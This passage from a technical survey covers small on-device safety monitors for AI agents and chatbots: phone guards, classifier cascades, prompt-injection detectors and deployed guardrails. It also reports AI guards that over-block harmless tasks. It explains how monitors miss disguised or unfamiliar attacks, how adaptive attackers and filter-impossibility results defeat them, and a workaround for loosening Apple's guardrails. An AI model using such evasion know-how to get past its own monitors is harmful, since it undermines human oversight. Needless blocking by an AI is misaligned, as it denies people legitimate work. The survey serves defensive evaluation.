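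The false-positive rates are less certain than the timing. On a larger set of 1,278 runs from the same benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini flagged 36% of harmless runs and the patterns flagged 19%, which reverses their order. *StepShield* attributes the difference to how the researchers generated the harmless runs. On that set, 59% of GPT-4.1-mini's detections were timely, still far more than the patterns' 26%. GPT-4.1-mini is also a cloud model, and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano flagged only 24% of harmful runs.

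On the larger set, GPT-4.1-mini was timely in 52% of detections when it was given only the current step, 59% with the previous five steps added, and 55% with the whole history. Including the whole history also raised the delay of each cloud call from 710 to 850 milliseconds. A short window is therefore a good default, but it drops any evidence older than a few steps.

### How MobileGrail keeps old evidence

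MobileGrail, the phone guard by Zhang and colleagues, combines a short window with a written record. Before each action, the guard receives:

- the user's request
- the current screenshot and the text of its controls
- the action the agent proposes
- up to three earlier screenshots with the actions taken on them
- the record from the previous check.

The record lists what the user authorised, including details the agent has since looked up. It separately lists unauthorised instructions and actions, and operations the agent has completed. The guard updates the record in the same pass that produces its verdict, so it doesn't need a second model.

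Suppose a user asks the agent to send $30 to Daniel. At step 2 the agent finds Daniel's number in WhatsApp, and the guard adds it to the record. At step 6 the agent selects a different recipient. The three earlier screenshots now cover steps 3 to 5, so only the record shows that the recipient is wrong. The agent enters the amount at step 7 and taps "Send" at step 8, which opens a confirmation screen. At step 9 it taps "Confirm", which sends the money.

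Keeping unauthorised instructions in a separate list stops them from becoming part of the task. For example, a user asks the agent to check a colleague's pending invitation against an email, and the email also says to revoke the invitation. An ordinary summary might list both the check and the revocation as things to do. The list of completed operations helps the guard check requests that depend on order or number, such as backing up photos before deleting them or sending a report only once. Because the guard writes its own record, one wrong entry could cause errors in every later check.

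### Separate verdicts for "unsafe" and "block"

MobileGrail gives two verdicts on each action. "Unsafe" means the action would itself break the user's authorisation or the safety policy, and "block" means the agent must not take it. An unsafe verdict always forces a block. In the transfer, only "Confirm" at step 9 is unsafe, but the guard may block from step 6, when the wrong recipient first appears.

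A guard with a single label can stop the transfer early only by labeling step 6 unsafe, which trains it to treat choosing a recipient as dangerous in general. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in OS-Sentinel, an earlier cloud-based phone monitor, which blocked 57% of harmless tasks.

The "Send" button completes the payment in some apps and opens a confirmation screen in others. The guard can't predict which will happen before the tap, so training doesn't penalize either safety verdict for that button.

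Zhang and colleagues trained the guard in an environment of 32 apps, most of them working imitations of products such as Gmail and Uber. The software behind each app logs every change, so the researchers know which tap caused a change such as a money transfer. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the teacher for distillation, wrote a record, an explanation and both verdicts for 21,605 steps. Its prompt contained detailed rules for each app and many worked examples. The small guard learned to produce the same outputs from a much shorter prompt, so it doesn't have to process those rules at every check.

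Reinforcement learning then adjusted the timing. The guard generates several responses to the same step, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

| Step | Unsafe, block | Safe, block | Safe, allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the violation ("Confirm") | +3 | +1 | −3 |
| Might complete it ("Send") | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Other steps from the wrong recipient onward | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Steps with no reason to intervene | −2 | 0 | +2 |

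At steps 6 and 7, a guard that labels the action safe gets the same score whether it blocks or waits. The largest penalty is for letting the violation through.

### What MobileGrail stopped

The main test, MobileVeto, has 210 attack runs. Each has a matching harmless run in which the agent performs the same kind of operation with permission. In the table, a violation counts as stopped if the guard judged the final action unsafe and blocked it.

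| Guard | Violations stopped | Blocked too early | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, in the cloud | 95.5% | 13.4% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted | 80.7% | 35.2% | 17.1% |
| MobileGrail, 2 billion parameters | 76.2% | 5.2% | 15.7% |
| MobileGrail, 1.6 billion parameters | 58.3% | 3.8% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, prompted | 64.5% | 58.6% | 75.7% |

The 2-billion-parameter model was unusable before training, but afterward it came close to a 27-billion-parameter model. The trained model still missed 20.3% of violations, compared with 3.4% for Gemini, and blocked about one in six harmless tasks. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 1.7% per step would block about that share of ten-step tasks. Everyday tasks may trigger fewer false alarms, since the harmless tasks in this test all involved sensitive operations such as payments and file sharing.

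The guard stopped 76.0% of violations on apps left out of training and 76.7% on apps included in it. This suggests that it learned something general about authorisation, although the same research team built both groups of apps.

Zhang and colleagues tested the record by training versions of the guard on labels from another teacher, GPT-5.6 Luna, without reinforcement learning. With the full record, the guard stopped 82.8% of violations and blocked 20.5% of harmless tasks. Without the lists of authorised and unauthorised items, it stopped 73.1% of violations and blocked 31.9% of harmless tasks. When an ordinary summary replaced the lists, it stopped 77.6% and blocked 23.8%, and the output was 60% longer.

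The clearest evidence comes from 35 pairs of steps in which the agent takes the same action, once with permission and once without. The guard judged both steps correctly in 22 pairs with the full record but in only 7 without those lists. Removing the list of completed operations had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

### Speed and memory on a phone

Zhang and colleagues measured speed on a Qualcomm reference device with a Snapdragon 8 Elite. The fastest version had 4-bit weights, wrote a one-sentence explanation, and had not gone through reinforcement learning. It took a median of 4.7 seconds per check, and one check in ten took more than about 7.4 seconds. It stopped 71.4% of violations and blocked 14.3% of harmless tasks; the 76.2% above is for a different version. At the fastest version's mean of 5.1 seconds per check, checking 20 actions would add about 100 seconds to a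 task. Gemini took a median of 5.1 seconds when called over the network from the same device.

The guard took about 2.4 seconds to read about 2,270 tokens and about as long to write 73. Each screenshot appears in up to four consecutive checks, so the phone caches its processed form instead of processing it again, which made reading much faster. With 8-bit weights and longer explanations, caching cut the median time from 9.3 to 7.7 seconds for this guard and from 15.4 to 6.8 seconds for the 1.6-billion-parameter one.

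The 2-billion-parameter guard took up 3.67 GiB of memory (about 3.9 gigabytes). Its language weights need only about 1 gigabyte at 4 bits, so a memory budget based on the number of parameters would have been far too low. The guard would not fit in the 3 gigabytes available on the 8-gigabyte phone in the earlier example. On the 12-gigabyte phone, it would leave about 3 gigabytes for the agent. The smaller guard used only 1.1 GiB but stopped far fewer violations.

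These measurements come from replaying recorded runs one step at a time, so no live agent was running on the phone. An agent waits for the monitor's verdict before each action, so the two models would mostly use the processor at different times, but both would have to stay in memory.

A separate online test used a live agent with 27 billion parameters. The agent's weights alone would take 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, and the test doesn't show that a phone can run both the agent and the guard. Across 110 tasks, adding the guard cut fully successful attacks from 13 to 3 and raised completed tasks from 48 to 58. Completion can rise because the guard gives feedback on what the agent did wrong when it blocks an action, and the agent can then continue with the user's task. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18 because the benchmark counts an attack as partial if the guard stops it midway.

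### Other guards for tool-using agents

Some newer guards can also ask the user a question. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter open guard that tells the agent to continue, ask or stop. Its training data mark when a risk first becomes visible, which step breaks the rules, and the last step at which someone can still prevent the harm. Once the risk is visible, asking scores +1 and stopping scores +0.5, but at that last step only stopping earns a positive score.

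The guard is also trained on its own false alarms. When the same kind of false alarm recurs, the model writes a rule explaining why the action was harmless. The rule is kept only if it marks as harmless at least half of a sample of those alarms and none of the known violations it is tested on. Across five benchmarks, the guard's recall minus its false-positive rate was 53.0 percentage points, compared with 46.2 for the next-best open guard.

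Writing a question for the user takes time. *Safety Sentry* (2026) describes a guard that can execute an action, ask the user about it or refuse it. The guard took 1.57 seconds per step on an Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU, and wrote 78 tokens on average. Llama Guard 3-8B took 0.15 seconds on the same GPU because it wrote three tokens. At the Snapdragon's 30 tokens a second, writing 78 tokens would take 2.6 seconds.

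*StepGuard* (2026) reports that each check took 0.6 seconds and about 196 tokens. With about four checks per task, the checks took only 7% of the total task time. This low overhead depends on fast hardware. The guard processed more than 300 tokens a second, and writing about 196 tokens at the phone's speed would take 6.5 seconds per check.

The same trade-off appears in robots. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares how much time different guards add to a whole task. Fixed rules added almost nothing, guards that made a single call to a trained model at each check added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and one that reasoned about every low-level action added 22.8 seconds. The times would differ on a robot's own computer, but the guards would probably rank in the same order.

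A desktop computer can run a more elaborate monitor. *ClawKeeper* (2026) protects OpenClaw, an agent that people can install on their own machines, with a second agent that watches it. Running both on one machine lets the second agent scan local files and OpenClaw's add-ons for threats, but takes roughly twice as much computing power as running OpenClaw alone.

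## Where small monitors fail on unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

A monitor that scores well on a benchmark can fail on a real device for four reasons. The data may be unfamiliar, even when nobody is trying to evade the monitor. A user may disguise a harmful request while keeping its meaning, for example by altering the spelling. An attacker may adapt to the particular monitor and search for inputs that it clears. The task model may also be able to interpret a harmful request that the monitor cannot, so the monitor clears it and the task model carries it out. More training data can help with unfamiliar sources and known disguises, but it helps much less against an attacker who keeps looking for new disguises.

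### Simple and neural classifiers in three conditions

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers simple enough for a CPU with neural models that run on a GPU, then combines them in a cascade called GuardChain. The researchers gathered 43,523 distinct prompts from nine public sources, 55% of them malicious, for three tests. For familiar data, they mixed all nine sources, then set some prompts aside for testing. For unfamiliar data, they trained on four sources and tested on the other five, which supplied 3,196 malicious prompts and 100 harmless ones. For altered spelling, they swapped letters in the familiar prompts for similar-looking symbols, misspelled words and inserted invisible characters.

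The CPU classifiers count words or letter sequences and learn how strongly each one indicates an attack. A support vector machine (SVM) adds up these weights, while LightGBM and a random forest combine many decision trees. Mamba is a neural network with 130 million parameters that reads a prompt in order and updates a fixed-size summary as it goes. DeBERTa is an encoder, and Gemma is a 2-billion-parameter language model retrained as a classifier.

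| Classifier | F1, familiar | F1, unfamiliar | Attacks caught, unfamiliar | F1, altered spelling | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on words | 0.964 | 0.424 | 27% | 0.910 | 3 ms, CPU |
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 0.412 | 26% | 0.948 | 49 ms, CPU |
| Random forest | 0.960 | 0.114 | 6% | 0.939 | 67 ms, CPU |
| Mamba | 0.960 | 0.981 | 98% | 0.927 | 24 ms, GPU |
| DeBERTa | 0.963 | 0.645 | 48% | 0.684 | 27 ms, GPU |
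| Gemma | 0.974 | 0.795 | 67% | 0.687 | 49 ms, GPU |

The CPU was a 32-core server and the GPU an Nvidia A100, so the delays do not apply to a phone.

On familiar data, LightGBM scored within 1 point of Gemma at about a fifth of the cost, $2.77 per million requests compared with $13.54. But the two took almost the same time, so the saving comes entirely from cloud rental prices, about $0.20 an hour for the CPU machine and $1.01 for the GPU one. It doesn't apply to anyone who already owns the hardware. The SVM is the better candidate for a local device because it is faster and its F1 is nearly as high.

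Every CPU classifier did badly on unfamiliar sources. A classifier that counts words gives almost no weight to words absent from its training data, so an attack in new vocabulary scores about the same as harmless text. F1 is a poor guide in this test because 97% of the prompts are malicious, and a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.985. Mamba scored 0.981 but wrongly flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts.

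LightGBM scored 0.948 on altered spelling, 26 points above Gemma, but that version had probably trained on altered text. In the study's appendix, LightGBM scores only 0.35 on altered spelling, apparently after training on clean text. This suggests that the lead came from the training data rather than from a strength of simple classifiers.

Training data may also explain Mamba's success on unfamiliar sources. A single version of Mamba produced all three of its scores, and it seems to have trained on the shuffled prompts, which include about 70% of the prompts from the five sources meant to be unfamiliar. LightGBM scores 0.99 on those sources in the appendix, apparently after training on prompts from them too. The study is therefore good evidence that word-counting classifiers fail on new sources, but much weaker evidence that Mamba succeeds on them.

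### How many attacks escaped the cascade

GuardChain applies a list of fixed text patterns, then LightGBM, then Mamba. LightGBM passes a prompt to Mamba only if it scores the prompt between 0.35 and 0.65. On the unfamiliar sources, 20% of prompts reached Mamba, and this raised the cascade's F1 from 0.435 to only 0.573.

Majhi and colleagues report that LightGBM confidently called 72% of the unfamiliar attacks harmless, but the figure from their own counts is 57 to 60%. The 72% is 2,307 of 3,196 attacks, which is every attack that the patterns and LightGBM missed when deciding alone, whatever LightGBM's confidence. Mamba caught 397 of these when it was added, so LightGBM had been unsure enough to escalate them. The cascade still missed 1,910. Mamba misses only about 80 of the 3,196 attacks when it checks them all, so LightGBM must have confidently cleared between 1,830 and 1,910. The full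 cascade's recall was 40%, which would have been impossible if 72% of attacks had never reached Mamba.

On familiar data, the cascade did worse than LightGBM alone, with an F1 of 0.911 versus 0.968, because the fixed patterns classified 18% of the prompts and got many of them wrong. It was also slower than running Mamba on everything, at 33 milliseconds versus 24. On a device without a suitable accelerator, the cascade would be faster. Mamba took 1.7 seconds per prompt on a CPU, while a cascade that sent it 2% of prompts would average about 65 milliseconds.

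### Why confident errors defeat routing by uncertainty

A rule that escalates uncertain cases misses confident errors, as with the path traversal attacks described earlier. If an attack and a shopping list both score 0.01, a rule based on the score alone cannot escalate one without the other.

Escalating a wider range of scores improves F1 but sends many more prompts to Mamba. With the LightGBM version that did badly on altered spelling, escalating scores between 0.45 and 0.55 sent 4% of prompts to Mamba and gave an F1 of 0.35. Escalating scores between 0.15 and 0.85 sent 34% and gave 0.65, still well below the 0.93 that Mamba scored alone. Majhi and colleagues also trained a router on familiar prompts to decide what to escalate. On altered spelling it escalated only 0.4% of prompts and F1 fell to 0.31, so a trained router can be misled by unfamiliar data as badly as the monitor itself.

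Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured confident error in three small prompt-injection detectors, one from the company ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, then kept the threshold fixed while changing the kind of attack. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. Biswas also calculated a severity for the misses, where p is the detector's score:

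severity = average of (1 − p) over the missed attacks

Severity stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 throughout, but it could not have fallen below 0.97, because missed attacks always score below the threshold and the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028. The scores for all attacks, caught or missed, are better evidence. For instructions hidden in emails and tables, the average score was below 0.1, so a cascade that escalates inputs with middling scores would have escalated few of these attacks.

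The usual measure of calibration can hide this problem when attacks are rare. On hidden scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard had an overall calibration error of only 0.06, but an error of 0.91 on the attacks alone. Biswas proves that m confidently missed attacks among N inputs add at most m/N to the overall error. If a phone receives 10 unsafe requests in 10,000 and its monitor confidently clears all 10, these misses add at most 0.001 to the overall error.

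Some confident errors happen because the threshold is set wrong for those inputs. Biswas also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a general model prompted to judge each input. It missed 80% of the hidden instructions that hijacked a model's output, but its AUROC on them was 0.91, so most attacks scored higher than most harmless text. Ahmed and colleagues found the same with one unfamiliar family of attacks. Their filter gave those attacks an average score of 0.05 and missed all 60 at its normal threshold of 0.25. At a threshold of 0.03, it caught all 60 and flagged none of 2,000 harmless prompts. But a developer would have needed examples of the new attack to know to choose 0.03.

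When a detector's scores no longer separate the two groups, no threshold will make it reliable. ProtectAI's detector had an AUROC of 0.42 on the hijacking instructions, which is worse than guessing. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* explores ways of adjusting a guard's confidence after training, but an adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order cannot improve the AUROC.

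### Testing on sources left out of training

Most published scores come from tests that draw training and test prompts from the same sources, which can inflate accuracy. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports a detector with 100% accuracy on a random split and 75.5% when three attack types were missing from the training data. In the random split, 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

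In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) repeated this kind of test with probes on four task models. Fomin used 18 public datasets, holding out each in turn for testing and training the probe on the others.

| Task model | AUROC, sources mixed | AUROC, source left out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |

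Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can get the right answer by recognising where a prompt came from. The source is easy to recognise, since a separate classifier identified it from the activations at least 86% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier rely less on the source, but none closed the gap, and the best improved accuracy by 0.7 points.

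The gap was largest for the two models small enough for a phone. They are from a different family than the other two, so size may not fully explain the gap. Individual results varied more than the averages suggest. On a dataset of attacks hidden in tool results, the probe caught 99% on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen3.5-2B.

For agents, the form of the input matters as well as its source. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen injection detectors on the text that tools return to an agent, such as calendar entries and product records. AgentDojo and τ-bench supplied tool results, while BIPIA consists of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. For the detection rates in the table, the threshold was set separately on each benchmark so that the detector flags 1% of harmless inputs. A real deployment could not choose its threshold on the test data, so these rates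 are optimistic.

| Detector | Parameters | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 71 million | 61% | 61% | 32% |
| PIGuard | 184 million | 2% | 53% | 95% |
| Horizon-Labs | 308 million | 82% | 100% | 38% |
| Prismor | 1.5 billion | 72% | 15% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 8 billion | 55% | 78% | 8% |

A developer who chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score would get a detector that catches almost no attacks on AgentDojo. At its normal threshold, it also flags 30% of AgentDojo's harmless tool results, including a confirmation that a password had changed, and would stop 60% of tasks. False-positive rates were fairly consistent between the two agent benchmarks, so a developer can learn something about false alarms on one agent by testing on another.

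Liu traced PIGuard's results to its training data, which include 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The data also include 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When those 53 attacks appeared inside tool results, PIGuard caught them no more often than attacks it had never trained on. Horizon-Labs's training data don't overlap with any of the benchmarks, but its training inputs resemble an agent's inputs.

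Guards for chatbots also do much worse on new prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten of them on public benchmarks and on 145 new prompts, many of which presented a harmful request as ordinary professional work. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard fell from 91% on the benchmarks to 34% on the new prompts.

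Some of the accuracy drops in Young's results reflect the mix of prompts rather than worse detection. The public set includes hundreds of harmless prompts and the new set only ten, so a guard that rarely flags anything loses accuracy on the new set even if its recall is unchanged. Llama Guard 3-8B's accuracy fell from 51% to 25%, but it caught only 22% of harmful prompts across the whole test, so it was hardly better at catching the familiar ones. Qwen3Guard caught 82% overall, and its drop reflects worse detection of new prompts. With so few new prompts, each accuracy figure for that set could be off by about 8 points.

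Young also found that two guards answered a harmful request instead of judging it, in 11 to 14% of their responses. Limiting the output to a few verdict tokens, as in Meta's compressed Llama Guard, prevents this and saves memory.

### Where size helps and where training data matters more

Several comparisons show little benefit from a larger guard. *UniGuard* (2026) describes how to train one guard for several kinds of safety check. Versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters were only marginally better than one with 0.6 billion on unfamiliar kinds of check, but the trained 4-billion version was much better than the same guard without this training. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), a test across many subject areas, the 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian had a higher average F1 than the 5-billion one. In Liu's results, Horizon-Labs also caught more than a prompted model 26 times its size.

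Young suggests that smaller guards may generalise better, because Llama Guard 3-1B was more accurate overall than the 8-billion-parameter version. That comparison is misleading because the smaller guard flagged 36% of harmless prompts and the larger one 3%, so they were operating at very different thresholds. ShieldGemma offers a fairer comparison. Its 2-billion-parameter version caught 45% of harmful prompts with a 6% false-positive rate, while its 9-billion-parameter version caught 32% with a 4% false-positive rate.

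Size makes a clearer difference among very small monitors. In Biswas's tests, the smaller Prompt Guard model missed 90% of hidden scams and misinformation, while the larger one, with about four times as many parameters, missed 22%.

A larger model also seems to help when a guard has to understand something difficult, such as a less common language. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, had 19 guards judge 1,220 agent actions. They translated only the user's request, so any consistent change in the verdicts came from the language. Every statistically significant loss of recall was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The largest was 7.4 percentage points, for a 9-billion-parameter guard with requests in Amharic. Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters kept their recall, but some blocked up to 5 percentage points more harmless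 actions.

The effect can be much larger for a single request. TS-Guard blocked 12% of actions for one instruction, but 92% after the instruction was translated into Turkish. Guards built for agents changed their verdicts most often, which suggests that specialised training in English can make a guard less reliable in other languages.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much larger cloud model, never changed its verdict. It also gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the user's request, so it seems to have judged these actions without using the request. That approach would not work for a payment whose safety depends on what the user authorised.

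For a phone, this favours training the small guard on data that match the app before using more memory for a larger guard. The exceptions are languages and long histories that the small guard can't follow. For example, the 2-billion-parameter monitor caught fewer injections when it read the whole history.

### What quantization can hide

Compressing a guard may reduce its accuracy more on unfamiliar inputs than tests on familiar ones show. The evidence so far comes from other kinds of model. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports that 4-bit vision models for robots kept their accuracy on familiar images but became substantially less accurate on images in a different style or with simulated bad weather. Fedorov and colleagues found no measurable loss from compressing their guard, but they used Meta's own English test, so compression could still make the guard worse on unfamiliar prompts.

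Rounding is most likely to change close decisions, as it did with Shieldstral's borderline prompts. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) gives a simple condition for a verdict to survive:

largest change in any score < half the gap between the top two scores

If a guard scores "safe" at 2.0 and "unsafe" at 1.8 before converting the scores to probabilities, the verdict is guaranteed to stay the same only if rounding moves each score by less than 0.1. A cascade that escalates close decisions may therefore escalate different cases after compression.

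The remedy is again to choose the threshold using the version of the model that the device will run. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested this approach with models that could decline to answer science questions. The error rate stayed within the 10% limit at 16-, 8- and 4-bit precision. The method still needs calibration data that resemble real use.

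Quantization can also weaken the task model's own refusals, which leaves more for the monitor to catch. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B kept its medical accuracy better at 4 bits than any other model tested, but had the largest fall in refusals of harmful medical requests, 17.8%. A clinic that chose a model on accuracy alone would miss this fall. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B, whose safeguards weakened while its truthfulness stayed fairly stable.

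### Task models that understand more than their monitors

A small monitor can fail even when its training data are good, because the task model may follow a language, a code or a chain of reasoning that the monitor cannot. This gap in ability is probably narrower on a phone, where the task model is also small, than on a clinic's server that runs a 30-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter monitor. Upgrading only the task model widens the gap.

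Ball and Gluch (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some gaps of this kind cannot be closed. Assuming that certain cryptographic problems are hard to solve, they show that for some language models, harmful prompts are easy to create but no efficient prompt filter can tell them from harmless ones. They also identify a setting in which filtering the output is infeasible. They conclude that external filters alone cannot make a model safe.

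The proof shows that such models can exist, which rules out a general guarantee for filters. It doesn't show that a typical phone model is one of them, or how often a filter would fail in ordinary use, so it is no reason to abandon filters that catch most attacks. The result doesn't cover probes, because they read the model's internals, but that doesn't make them safe, and the probes described earlier had not faced attackers who knew about them.

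### Attackers who adapt to the monitor

All the detection rates in this section come from fixed sets of attacks. Fomin cites earlier research in which adaptive attackers got past twelve recent defences, and Liu treats the detection rates in the table above as upper limits for the same reason. Anthropic's cascade held up well against red-teamers, but they did not have its weights, whereas anyone can download the weights of an open local monitor.

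Some classifiers come with a certificate of robustness, which is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the verdict. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) examines cascades that accept the verdict of a classifier that can certify it. It proves that the cascade's guarantee can be false even when every classifier's own certificate is correct, because a small change to the input can also change which classifier decides. Most language-model guards have no certificates, but the result is a warning against inferring the strength of a cascade from separate tests of its parts.

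### Remedies and their costs

More varied training data is the most attractive remedy for a phone because it needs no extra memory or time on the device. LightGBM's two scores on altered spelling, 0.35 and 0.95, suggest how much the right examples can help. But the developer needs labelled examples from the app where the monitor will run, and the most useful ones may be private messages and screens.

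Training a small model on a new task can also make it worse at earlier ones. When Majhi and colleagues trained Mamba first on hate speech, toxicity and personal data, then on jailbreaks, its F1 score on toxic text fell from 0.63 to 0.30. A developer who adds examples of a new attack therefore has to repeat the old tests.

Software can undo some disguises before the monitor runs. Ahmed and colleagues' filter decodes Base64, a common way of writing data as plain letters and digits, and caught all 100 harmful prompts encoded that way. Undoing disguises takes very little computation, but it works only for those the developer has anticipated.

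A detector of unfamiliar inputs addresses confident errors more directly because it checks whether an input resembles the training data instead of relying on the monitor's confidence. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that flags unfamiliar prompts and then learns from them. The guard flagged at least 992 of 1,050 jailbreak prompts unlike its training data. The learning test used only prompts that the guard had already flagged, so the test gives no evidence about those the guard missed.

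The detector would also flag unfamiliar but harmless requests, such as those involving a new app, a new job or a second language. If it flagged 5% of 10,000 harmless requests, the larger monitor would have to check 500 more requests. Someone also has to label the new examples before the guard can learn from them, and an attacker might try to supply misleading ones.

Using two monitors with different weaknesses takes more memory and usually adds false alarms. Suppose each catches 80% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests, and either can block a request. If their errors are independent, together they catch 96% of attacks and flag about 2% of harmless requests. If they miss the same attacks, they still catch only 80%. On familiar data, the SVM and Mamba shared only 23% of their errors. But all three detectors tested on Biswas's hijacking instructions missed at least 69% of them. Those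 detectors came from two companies, so buying from different suppliers doesn't guarantee different weaknesses.

It may be better to use each monitor on the inputs it handles best. In Liu's tests, PIGuard did best on documents and Horizon-Labs on tool results. Together they have 492 million parameters, which take up about 1 gigabyte at 16 bits. Software that knows where a text came from could send it to only one of them. PIGuard's lead on documents may not hold outside BIPIA because of its training data.

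Limits on the task model's actions work even when every monitor is wrong. If ordinary code lets an agent pay only saved recipients, a planted instruction to pay a stranger fails however well the attacker has disguised it. The check takes almost no computation and does not depend on training data. This makes the agent less useful, because the user has to approve each new recipient and the agent can't finish some tasks alone. The agent can also still do some harm, such as paying a saved recipient the wrong amount, and limits on actions don't prevent harm from a chatbot's replies.

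## What deployed systems do, and who controls the monitor

A monitor, or a spending limit written in ordinary code, works only while the software that enforces it stays in place. On a local device, the operating system maker, the app developer and the owner can all change that software. Monitors in use today differ a good deal in who can loosen them or switch them off.

### Singapore's scam detector

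*On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026) announced a scam detector that Google DeepMind is building with GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. The detector runs a version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, on the user's phone. It checks messages written by people, so no task model runs beside it, but it still shares memory and battery with other apps. *Google partners Singapore government for latest AI tools to fight scams* (Siew, 2026) explains that cloud scanners cannot check encrypted messages. The phone can check them because it already decrypts them for the user.

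The design is a cascade. According to Punto Informatico's *Google crea AI anti-truffa che analizza i messaggi sullo smartphone*, a light program checks incoming messages for suspicious signs. If it finds any, the Gemma model reads a wider set of messages and looks for manipulation, such as impersonation or an unusual request. The article gives the example of a fake recruiter who chats normally for several days, then asks for a fee to complete the hiring. The light program may find nothing suspicious until the recruiter asks for money, and Google has not said how early the system would raise an alert.

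GovTech presented the first public version, an Android app called AntiScam Pango, on 4 November 2026. Radar Digital's *AntiScam Pango* (2026) describes it as a beta that mainly recognises scams in English. The app shows a warning that explains why it flagged the message, but doesn't block or delete the message.

The app can read only part of a conversation. Android gives it access to notifications as they arrive, so it gets the preview text of new messages, but it can't open the messaging apps or scroll back through old chats. Pango's *Are there messages the app might miss?* says it may not scan muted chats, or messages that arrive while the user already has the conversation open. The gap for open conversations seems serious, because a victim who is actively messaging a scammer will often have the chat on screen. The user's own replies don't produce notifications, so the app probably gets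 only the other person's messages.

Message text stays on the phone unless the user reports a message, and scanning works without a connection. Pango's *Does anything ever leave my phone?* adds that users can switch on analytics, which send aggregated information about the scam patterns the app detects. The app may also transmit technical data it needs to operate, according to Radar Digital.

There are no published figures for the app's delay or energy use, or for how it divides the work between the light program and Gemma. According to Pango's *Will the app slow down my phone or drain the battery?*, Standard mode has "minimal battery impact", while Enhanced mode, which is meant to catch scams that lack telltale words, drains the battery a little faster and runs only on recent phones with enough memory. This suggests that Enhanced mode loads a larger model.

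The one accuracy figure in circulation is 89%, reported by Posttoday (2026), a Thai news site, without a test set or false-positive rate. The article also says the model was in use from 14 October, but Punto Informatico described it as not yet available on that date, so the figure deserves some caution. Even if correct, it would not show that the app is useful. If the app caught 89% of scams and correctly cleared 89% of harmless messages, then among 10,000 messages with 10 scams it would raise about 9 true alarms and 1,100 false ones. To be useful, it would need a far lower false-positive rate. One way to reduce false alarms with little computation is to use the contact list, with the user's permission, to tell saved contacts from strangers. Pango's *What are the optional permissions* recommends this to limit extra alerts.

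### Checks built into phone models

Apple's Foundation Models framework gives apps access to the phone's built-in language model. The framework's guardrails flag content such as self-harm, violence and adult sexual material in the input and output, as *Introduction to Apple's FoundationModels* explains.

Developers can loosen these guardrails with a setting called permissive content transformations, but it applies only when the model returns plain text. If an app asks for structured data, such as a list of players and scores in a fixed format, the default guardrails still apply. *Safety and Best Practices*, a guide by an independent developer, describes a workaround in which the app keeps the permissive setting by asking for plain text written in JSON, a common data format.

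Apple's default guardrails block some harmless content. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a post on Apple's forum, a developer describes an app that can't produce structured data about the snooker player Judd Trump. The data come from a verified source, and the developer can't change the player's name. In an earlier thread, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a poster complains that the guardrails reject any news article about someone dying. An Apple employee replied that the framework team was investigating. A developer with a separate guard model could use examples from the app to set its blocking threshold, but with Apple's guardrails the developer can only report the problem to Apple and wait.

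On Android, apps only exchange text with the shared model, so a developer probably can't remove any checks that run inside the system. Microsoft trained Fara-7B's main protection into the model, so there is no separate check to switch off, but someone could weaken the protection by retraining the model. None of the three companies appears to publish how much memory or processor time its safety checks use.

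A platform's checks cover only the apps that use the platform's model. A developer who ships an open model inside an app can leave out such checks.

The platform's maker also decides which outside monitors can exist. Pango says the scam detector has no iPhone version because iOS gives apps no way to read notification text. iPhone owners therefore can't use it, even if they would accept the loss of privacy.

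### Monitors on an organisation's server

On a self-hosted server, the administrator chooses the guard model, sets its threshold and can delete it, while staff who use the server through a chat page can do none of this. A clinic's monitor can therefore stop these staff, but not the administrator, from misusing the model. It could not reliably stop an employee who had the model on a personal laptop.

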